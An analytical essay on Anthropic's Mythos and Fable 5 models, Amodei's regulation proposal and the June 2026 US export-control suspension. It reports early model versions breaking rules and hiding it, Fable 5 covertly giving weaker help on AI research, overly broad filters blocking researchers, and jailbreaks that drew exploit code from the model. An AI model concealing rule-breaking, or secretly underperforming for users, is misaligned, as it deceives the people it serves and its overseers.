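Amodei's main model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), though he also mentions cars and drugs. A manufacturer must show the FAA that a new airliner design meets detailed safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the agency can ground a design that proves unsafe. The comparison is good support for the modest point that a society can depend on a dangerous technology without leaving its safety entirely to the companies that make it.

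It is less useful as a guide to how the tests would work. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and much less developed than the science of testing aircraft. The Mythos Preview system card suggests this was still true in 2026. Anthropic reported that the model had saturated many of the company's most objective tests, so it relied more on trends and staff opinions. Late in the process, it also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

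Unlike aircraft, which are mostly dangerous when they malfunction, Mythos Preview is dangerous when it works well for someone who wants to misuse it. The same skill is valuable to defenders, so blocking the model also harms security. An inspector therefore cannot decide whether such a model is safe without knowing who will use it and with which filters. The framework allows for this by judging models as deployed, much as drug regulation can keep a medicine off open sale but let doctors prescribe it.

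An airliner also needs approval before it enters service, but nothing in the framework clearly requires an evaluator or agency to approve a model before its developer releases it. The developer would publish a system card at release, and the evaluator would review the latest risk report, which could be months old. Amodei's 2023 proposal was stricter because models had to pass their tests before release. Even the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 provides for government access to models before release.

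Amodei expects that the comparison with aircraft may soon stop fitting, because the most powerful systems could become more like nuclear materials that can be made into weapons, and would then need stricter rules. His example is severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He does not propose those rules yet, for the same reason he gave for waiting in 2024.

### "Beyond doubt"

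Amodei writes that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now "tools of global and national ...". This claim goes further than the evidence public on 10 June, which supported a large advance in building exploits but included no successful attack on a well-defended network. Outsiders could also check only a few of the flaws Anthropic had counted.

The best defence of the phrase is how governments reacted, from the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs to the NSA's use of the model despite the ban. A technology that governments treat as strategically important affects their strategy, even if they have misjudged it. But the earliest alarm was based on Anthropic's own briefings.

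Strategic importance does not lead directly to safety regulation either. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* observes that Amodei puts AI in the same category as nuclear weapons, not consumer technology. A government that agreed might acquire as many of these models as possible for its own use. Trump's memorandum of 5 June to the security agencies already suggested this approach.

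Amodei's case for regulation requires only the narrower claim that unrestricted release of such a model could plausibly cause serious harm. The evidence on Mythos Preview supports this claim much better than the broader one. Governments routinely require safety tests when serious harm is plausible, without waiting for proof.

### From one danger to four

Cybersecurity is only one of the four areas in which Amodei wants mandatory testing. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview was fairly reassuring in the other three. Anthropic concluded in the system card that catastrophic risks "remain low".

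Anthropic thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was substantially uncertain about this. In one trial, the plans that biology PhD graduates and the model alone produced for a catastrophic scenario all had critical shortcomings. Anthropic considered the risk from known biological weapons very low but not negligible with its safeguards in place.

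It rated the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions had broken rules they appeared to recognise and then tried to hide it.

Anthropic's technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It was less confident in its conclusion about the risk from automated research than it had been for any previous model.

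Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence for binding rules in these three areas. Amodei's reasoning about 2024 also counts against his case, since he argued that rules for poorly understood risks tend to miss their target.

His best reply is that the cyber skills were partly a surprise. Anthropic says they came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Further improvements of this kind could produce other dangerous abilities, and regulators who tested only for hacking would miss them. Testing is also a much lighter burden than a ban, because a model that poses little biological risk would pass. The framework lets developers choose their own evaluations, which reduces the risk of writing the wrong test into law but makes it harder to compare results across companies.

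Amodei also cites separate evidence on automated research, a report Anthropic published on 4 June about AI systems that help to build their successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the report arguably more important than the government's June order against the company's new models, and said it warned of a breakthrough perhaps two years away. The case for regulating automated research depends more on this report than on Mythos Preview, but both come from Anthropic.

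### One company's restraint

No law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, so opponents of regulation can correctly cite the model as one case in which voluntary restraint worked.

Anthropic's written policy did not require the restriction either. A comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, offers two interpretations. Either the policy failed to stop a dangerous release, or Anthropic was responding to a specific threat rather than the general kind of danger the policy addresses. The second interpretation fits the system card better, because the card's summary of catastrophic risks under the policy has no separate entry for cyberattacks. Under both interpretations, keeping the model off the market depended on the judgement of the people in charge, and nobody outside the company could have relied on the policy to do it.

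The policy also changes often. Anthropic first published it in 2023 and lists four versions that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. The AI commentator Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first of these broke promises that many people had relied on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. This is a fair defence, but also an argument for legislation, because a company can more easily keep a burdensome promise if the law holds its competitors to the same standard.

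*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic failed to publish an assessment of the model when its policy required one. Under the framework, developers would have to follow their published safety rules and certify each year that they had done so, and would face penalties for material misrepresentation.

The strongest argument for Amodei's position is that the next developer may not withhold its model. Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Days before the essay, it warned that if only one company stopped developing the most powerful systems, its rivals would race ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Withholding one model could give defenders time but could not stop other companies from releasing theirs. OpenAI had already made GPT-5.5 generally available,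 and it had some of the same skills as Mythos Preview.

American law also could not stop a Chinese developer from releasing a similar model in China, which David Sacks expected within about six months. Amodei's answer is to tighten export controls on chips and to build a coalition of democracies with compatible safety rules. Those measures might help with later models, but a coalition would probably take much longer than six months to form.

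### What a regulator would have decided

If the framework had been law in early 2026, it would have covered Anthropic and almost certainly Mythos Preview. Competent evaluators would have noticed the model's hacking skills, since government bodies and other outside testers did so before the announcement. A fixed test written into the law might have missed the change. The Cybench puzzles, for example, would have shown no difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Evaluators might also have received an unfinished version, as AISI did at first, and underestimated the final one.

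Anthropic disclosed more about Mythos Preview, and sooner, than the reporting rules in its proposed law would have required. It made an early version of the model available for internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The framework requires a system card only for a general release, so neither the internal use nor Project Glasswing would have required one. The next six-monthly risk report would have covered the model, perhaps months later.

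An evaluator would have assessed the model as Anthropic deployed it, with about 50 selected organisations using it for defence. The evaluator would probably have found no significant risk of catastrophe, so the agency would have had no grounds to intervene.

An open release without filters might have led to a different decision, depending on the definition of catastrophe. Anthropic's voluntary policy reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Its standard for legal compliance is lower and includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. The framework recommends a definition in line with California's SB 53. A large cyberattack could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage without threatening human existence.

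The law would therefore probably not have changed Anthropic's decision. Supporters can accept this because they want the law for developers who would decide differently. But the framework is weakest against a developer who releases a dangerous model quickly. The agency might learn of the danger only after the release and then have to go to court, although Anthropic suggests fast-tracked lawsuits and temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risks. An order could still cut off access to a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it could not recover copies of a model whose weights the company had published for download. To prevent such a release, Congress would have to require developers to pass an evaluation first, as Amodei proposed in 2023.

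## The release of Fable 5 the day before, and how the essay was received

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on public sale on 9 June 2026, and Amodei published his warning about Mythos-class models the next day. If Fable 5's safeguards work, the model is reasonably safe and selling it was consistent with his call for rules against unsafe models, but if they don't, Anthropic was selling a model that posed the danger he described.

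### Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5's filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They pass risky requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

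Anthropic drew these categories broadly. The cyber classifiers block work on exploits and on other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, so for Fable 5 it diverted most requests in both fields.

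One reason was a test on a simple virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than AI systems built specifically for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Amodei's essay offers no test results for its claim that biological risks may soon follow. This test gives the claim only modest support, because shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict.

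The evidence on whether the safeguards hold up is mixed. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tests with the classifiers on, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with attacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

A universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, would be more serious. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding one, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic released the model anyway. It thought nobody could rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that they could be caught before anyone used them at scale.

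To catch them, Anthropic needs records of how people use the model, so it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. This includes traffic from business customers who reach the models through other companies' services. Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it. The Verge reported that Microsoft, one of the first Project Glasswing partners, had still limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over concerns about data retention.

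Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use it at no extra charge until 22 June. After that, Anthropic planned to charge them for usage until it had enough computing capacity to include the model in their plans again.

### Why Anthropic released it in June

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. The June release of Fable 5 followed that plan. Anthropic still described the abilities of Mythos-class models as a significant risk, but Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

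This explanation is coherent, but only a week earlier, on 2 June, Anthropic still considered its safeguards inadequate. On 9 June it credited several months of work and did not explain what had changed that week. It may have been waiting for final test results. It may also have decided to release sooner with cruder filters, as some of its wording suggests. It wrote that in biology the priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

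Biologists and security researchers bear part of the consequences of haste, because broad filters send their legitimate questions to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

### The hidden limits on AI research

Most of the anger in the first two days concerned a different safeguard. A paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would quietly give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) explains that this safeguard, unlike the others, did not notify the user. A follow-up by Fortune (2026) describes a silent switch to a less capable model, but the wording Goldman quotes from the card suggests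 that Fable 5 itself would answer, only less effectively.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but their secrecy made them matter far more. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the limits had caused it, and so had reason to doubt everything the model produced on the subject. Anthropic defended the limits as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms of use. The secrecy may also have had a practical purpose, since a filter is harder to work around when users can't see it trigger.

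Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He argued that the frontier would still advance and that Anthropic would gain power over everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, thought concentrating such abilities would slow scientific progress.

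The criticism most relevant to the essay came from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs had hyped AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Within two days, Anthropic apologised, told Fortune it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and said it would make the limits visible, but kept them in place. The reversal was in the news by the morning of 11 June, for example in Dent's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026) on the technology site Engadget.

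The episode partly supports Amodei's argument and partly weakens it. Automated AI research is one of the four areas in which he wants mandatory testing, so restricting help with it fits his stated concerns. But he wants outside testers and the government involved in judging what is dangerous, and Anthropic had decided on these limits alone, in a way that hampered its competitors but not its own researchers. The critics, however, knew about the limits only because Anthropic had disclosed them in the system card. Amodei had supported this kind of disclosure for years, and here it exposed a bad policy, which public pressure changed almost at once without any regulator.

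### How the release entered reports of the essay

The general press paid little attention to the release of Fable 5 the day before the essay. Of seven news reports on the essay from that week, two mentioned the release, and none accused Amodei of contradicting himself.

The two articles that mentioned the release only noted the sequence. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* (2026) says in a single sentence that Anthropic had released a different version on Tuesday without access to the cybersecurity capabilities. The cryptocurrency site BeInCrypto put the sequence in its headline, *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI a Day After Claude Fable 5 Launch*. Its article presents the two events as consistent and attributes to Amodei the argument that voluntary limits like Fable 5's cannot replace binding rules. That is a fair extension of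 his views, but the essay never names Fable 5.

The other five focused on other subjects. Axios concentrated on how ambitious the proposals were. Reuters's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) led with the dispute over state and federal rules. The Associated Press's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) concentrated on jobs and on a $200 million fund Anthropic had announced for research into AI's economic effects. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’ AI systems* (2026) covered the proposed audits and questioned Amodei's motives, again without mentioning the new model.

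ABC News had the best opportunity to ask about the release, because it interviewed Amodei on the day he published the essay. He talked about Mythos at length. "Imagine if China had built Mythos," he said, and predicted that China would have used it to attack the United States. *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) adds that Anthropic never released the model widely. This is true of Mythos Preview, but the article does not mention that a model of similar underlying ability had gone on public sale the day before.

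Axios came closest to claiming a contradiction, but it did so in its report on the release, the day before the essay came out. The report contrasted the caution in April with the launch in June. That contrast raises the question of whether the safeguards were ready, which Amodei could have faced even if he had not written about regulation.

Several of these reports also made the evidence sound stronger than it was. Leath wrote that Mythos could exploit thousands of bugs, when Anthropic had claimed only to have found thousands. Axios's story on the release said Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a Windows exploit, but that was the time to its first crash. BeInCrypto said Amodei had cited the model's 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, an AISI result that does not appear in the essay.

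Specialists noticed the release far more, and it drew some of their attention away from the essay. In *AI #172*, the AI commentator Zvi called Fable 5 the week's main event and postponed covering the essay because the new model had left him short of time. The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* lists the release, the government's later order against the new models and Anthropic's earlier call for an option to pause AI development, but not the essay.

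### The charge that the warning served sales

Anthropic had also filed confidentially for an initial public offering, which American Bazaar (2026) reported on 1 June. An Associated Press headline that Fortune ran beside Huamani's story on 11 June valued the company at $965 billion. Rozen described the planned listing as potentially one of the most consequential in years. Nolan and Goldman both pointed out that Fable 5 came out just over a week after the filing.

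A hostile reader could see the essay's warnings as marketing and its proposed rules as a way to protect Anthropic's lead. Warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. Anthropic advertised that power on 9 June, when it wrote that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The company would also find the proposed rules fairly easy to meet, because it already publishes system cards and risk reports and brings in outside evaluators. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the call for regulation had "the foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market", but conceded that this was difficult to prove. Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken of "fear-based marketing" in April, and Axios predicted in its report on the essay that both accusations would return.

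Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this reading well. He suggested taxing AI companies and raising the capital gains tax, which are unlikely to appeal to future shareholders. He also asked for a government power that could have blocked his own company's best-selling models. The $200 million fund is weaker evidence of sacrifice, since it is about 0.02% of the company's reported worth. A warning can be true even if it helps sales, and AISI's results on Mythos Preview do not depend on Anthropic's motives.

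A more sympathetic reader could point out that Anthropic had already done most of what the essay proposes to make mandatory. It withheld a model it thought too risky, built safeguards, had outsiders test them, published the results and then released a restricted version. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would require much the same steps and also make developers answer to the government.

Fable 5's release lacked that accountability. Anthropic alone decided that AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak was acceptable, and no American official had established power to review that judgement on safety grounds. Amodei's supporters can reasonably cite this as a reason for his proposal, but the release was also an example of the voluntary system he wanted to replace, carried out by a company that took more care than the law required.

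Both readings can be right, because Anthropic may profit from practices that would also be good to require by law. Cases where safety and sales conflict are more informative. Anthropic gave up two months of revenue from its strongest model when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and that counts in its favour. The hidden limits count against it, because they would have slowed its competitors while Anthropic lost almost nothing.

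At the end of the essay, Amodei rejected the view, which he said was popular in the AI industry, that public worry is a PR problem and that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that he considers it his duty to be open about them. This is a good answer to executives who want him to sound more cheerful, but it doesn't address Mueller's suspicion that the gloomy message is itself good for business.

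### Whether the timing was planned

Nothing in the essay, Anthropic's announcement or that week's coverage shows that Anthropic timed the release of Fable 5 and the essay to help each other. Reuters asked the company about the timing of its policy proposal and got no response.

Amodei thanks nine people by name for comments on drafts of the essay, so he had probably been working on it for some time. He must still have been revising it in the last week or so before publication, because it mentions President Trump's executive order of 2 June and Anthropic's report of 4 June on automated AI research. As chief executive he almost certainly knew when Fable 5 would launch, but that doesn't show that he chose the timing for effect.

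Other events could explain the date equally well. The executive order had just put government testing on the agenda, and on 8 June OpenAI had published its goals for sharing the gains from AI. In *AI #173*, a week after his first mention of the essay, Zvi called the publication of Anthropic's two policy frameworks "an interesting timing choice". The remark shows that an informed reader found the timing odd, but it is not evidence that the timing was planned.

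### Timing and existing opinions

Existing opinions of Anthropic explain the verdicts on the essay better than its timing does. Mueller's objection would have applied whenever Anthropic led the market. The charge of fear-based marketing was already two months old. David Sacks had said in April that Anthropic had cried wolf. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

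Readers who already took the risks seriously criticized the essay for other reasons. Zvi called it "another soft-pedaling essay" and thought the obligations it proposed for developers were unambitious. *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, a commentary named after the slow-moving tree creature in Amodei's opening, remarked that his long policy essays had become their own subgenre. Neither comment depends on Anthropic's release of Fable 5 the day before.

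The hidden limits in the release probably did more harm than its date. Ball's remark gave a fresh example to people who suspected that safety talk was a cover for monopoly, during the same two days that Amodei was asking for public trust. Seven news reports and a handful of commentators cannot show how many readers changed their minds, but the controversy at least gave sceptics more specific grounds for suspicion than the release date.

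The government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only about two days after the essay appeared. By 15 June, when Fudan University published *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), analysts were already discussing the essay and the order together.

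## The US government suspends the new models, 12 to 30 June

On 10 June Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI models. On 12 June, without such a law, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 using export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the essay, remained available to its existing users, but officials' unease about who those users were had helped lead to the order.

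### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Project Glasswing partners.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the news reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on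 the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down, but no details of the threat. Anthropic left them running. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models worldwide.

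Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not forbid sales to Americans, and a company that could check its users' nationality might have kept serving American users. As a safety measure, the order was aimed at foreign governments and would have done little to stop an American criminal.

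### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not specify which military uses.

David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had called Mythos "not magic" in the spring, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos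 to be regulated as a weapon.

Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials first asked, but whether it also refused to fix the model is disputed. Sacks publicly said it did, citing conversations with people inside and outside government. Unnamed sources denied this, including one close to the company who told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

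Officials' distrust had begun with Mythos Preview. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive the model. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly complied with a request to cut off a global telecommunications firm. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

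*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had obtained Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision to a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the centre's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is therefore unclear which evaluation supported the order.

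The government also had defensible general arguments. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), the export attorney Dilyn Loveless sets out the legal argument that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model with civilian and military uses is what they are for. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) gives, without endorsing it, the policy argument that nobody can take a dangerous capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

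### Anthropic's reply

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company warned that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. It said every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5 from its smallest and cheapest line, could produce the exploit demonstration.

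Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had used Fable 5 for ordinary defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. The eventual remedy was a filter aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, which also fits a narrow problem better than a general failure of the safeguards.

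Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found it plausible that the department had the authority to issue it. The department can send a single company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But using a model over the internet may not count as an export, because the model never leaves the company's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests existing law did not clearly cover it.

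Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries but applied it to every foreigner. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, a practice Anthropic itself has often complained about. One company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

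### The return of the models

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the first talks ended in an impasse two days later. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of trusted partners. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that he exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the licence requirement. He also kept the right to change the list or bring the requirement back, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

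The version with fewer safeguards returned first because the government trusted its users. This was also the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, except that officials now approved the list of users.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the cost of blocking more harmless coding requests. It also promised to:

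- give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before broad release
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Separately, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic had used the first criterion to defend Fable 5, and the scale would make it part of a common standard.

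The full terms are uncertain. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he did not elaborate. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) complains that the two sides negotiated outside public view. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic agreed to wait for official approval before its next release.

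### Three readings of the order

Some commentators thought Amodei had got what he asked for. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, quotes the essay's passage on blocking models and concludes that Anthropic "directly asked for this to happen". *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, argues that a company that markets its product through fear makes the government more likely to agree and restrict the product.

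Officials seem to have taken the warnings seriously. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. But the order had few of the features Amodei wanted. He proposed that the government act on an assessment by a qualified third party. His company's framework would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, which rules out Amazon. An agency would also have needed evidence that Fable 5, with its safeguards on, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. A jailbreak that revealed minor, known flaws would hardly have met that standard.

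Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the order, but Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had attacked Fable 5's hidden limits, saw the episode as a reason to regulate by law rather than by improvisation. In *Leviathan Waking*, on his site Hyperdimensional, he imagines a country with no drug regulator. A company warns that its cancer drug is lethal at a slightly higher dose and sells it with precautions. A few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. The country goes from almost no regulation to extreme strictness within weeks. A real drug regulator must give its reasons in writing, stay within grounds set by law and allow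 appeals, but Lutnick's letter came with no comparable procedure.

Ball thought Anthropic had good reason, on paper, to believe it could release Fable 5. The June executive order expressly did not create a mandatory licence, its voluntary testing scheme did not yet exist, and Sacks had praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available. But Ball also called it naïve for a company in open conflict with the administration to proceed without explicit approval. Anthropic says it had that approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), in which case following Ball's advice would not have prevented the suspension.

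Ball's most useful distinction is between questions of fairness and technical questions. In his view, politicians are well placed to decide whether a company may secretly weaken its answers to some customers, but not to judge how severe a jailbreak is, especially when they are in a hurry and hold a grudge against the company. He wants Congress to pass a law that binds government as well as industry, with expert private bodies making the technical judgements under public oversight. This is close to Amodei's plan for independent evaluators.

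Researchers who spoke to Axios for *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* also wanted a settled process. Adam Gleave, head of the safety research firm FAR.AI, called the situation "very ad hoc". Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argued that government should hold the authority despite its current limits, because AI companies cannot be both players and referees. Helen Toner of Georgetown University favoured a technically capable agency, outside audits and legal liability.

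Toner also questioned the focus on public releases. Developers are eager to launch, so there will be pressure to finish any pre-release test quickly, and a model can be misused or stolen before its release. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models about once a quarter. Quarterly assessments would suit Mythos Preview better than the six-monthly reports in Anthropic's framework, because Anthropic's staff were using the model six weeks before its announcement.

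Opponents of regulation drew the opposite lesson. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" for American AI companies whenever somebody reports a flaw, and the Cato Institute (2026) said the directive failed to adhere to the rule of law. On this view, an administration that treats one company this way should not be given broader power to block models.

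The weakness of this argument is that the government needed no new power to suspend the models. Rejecting Amodei's proposal would leave export controls as they are, and Kessler told the House that companies now knew he had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the path in the executive order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI's next models, the GPT-5.6 family, also went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July. Still, the sceptics have a point that a new law would restrain officials only if it also stopped them from using export controls to get around it.

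### Anthropic's defence and the essay

In the essay, Amodei used Mythos Preview as proof of exceptional danger. Two days later, his company defended a newer model of similar underlying ability by saying that other public models could do the same thing. A critic could fairly question whether both claims were true.

In its defence, Anthropic said only that other models could match the narrow finding Amazon's jailbreak had drawn out of Fable 5, not everything the underlying model can do. That is consistent with its statement on 30 June that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, while Fable 5 offered "no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards.

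Both arguments depend on what Hoefer calls incremental risk, which is how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Mythos Preview added a great deal in April because no other model came close to it at building exploits. If Haiku could reproduce Amazon's finding, that finding gave attackers nothing new.

The defence still depends heavily on the safeguards. A jailbreak of Haiku can expose only Haiku's abilities, but a more thorough jailbreak of Fable 5 could expose something close to Mythos 5. An official who learned of one bypass had reason to worry about the next, especially because Anthropic thought it likely that somebody would eventually find a universal one. Weaker models produce the same output, which settles how much harm this jailbreak could do but not how likely a worse one is. The thousands of hours of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak are better evidence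 of that likelihood.

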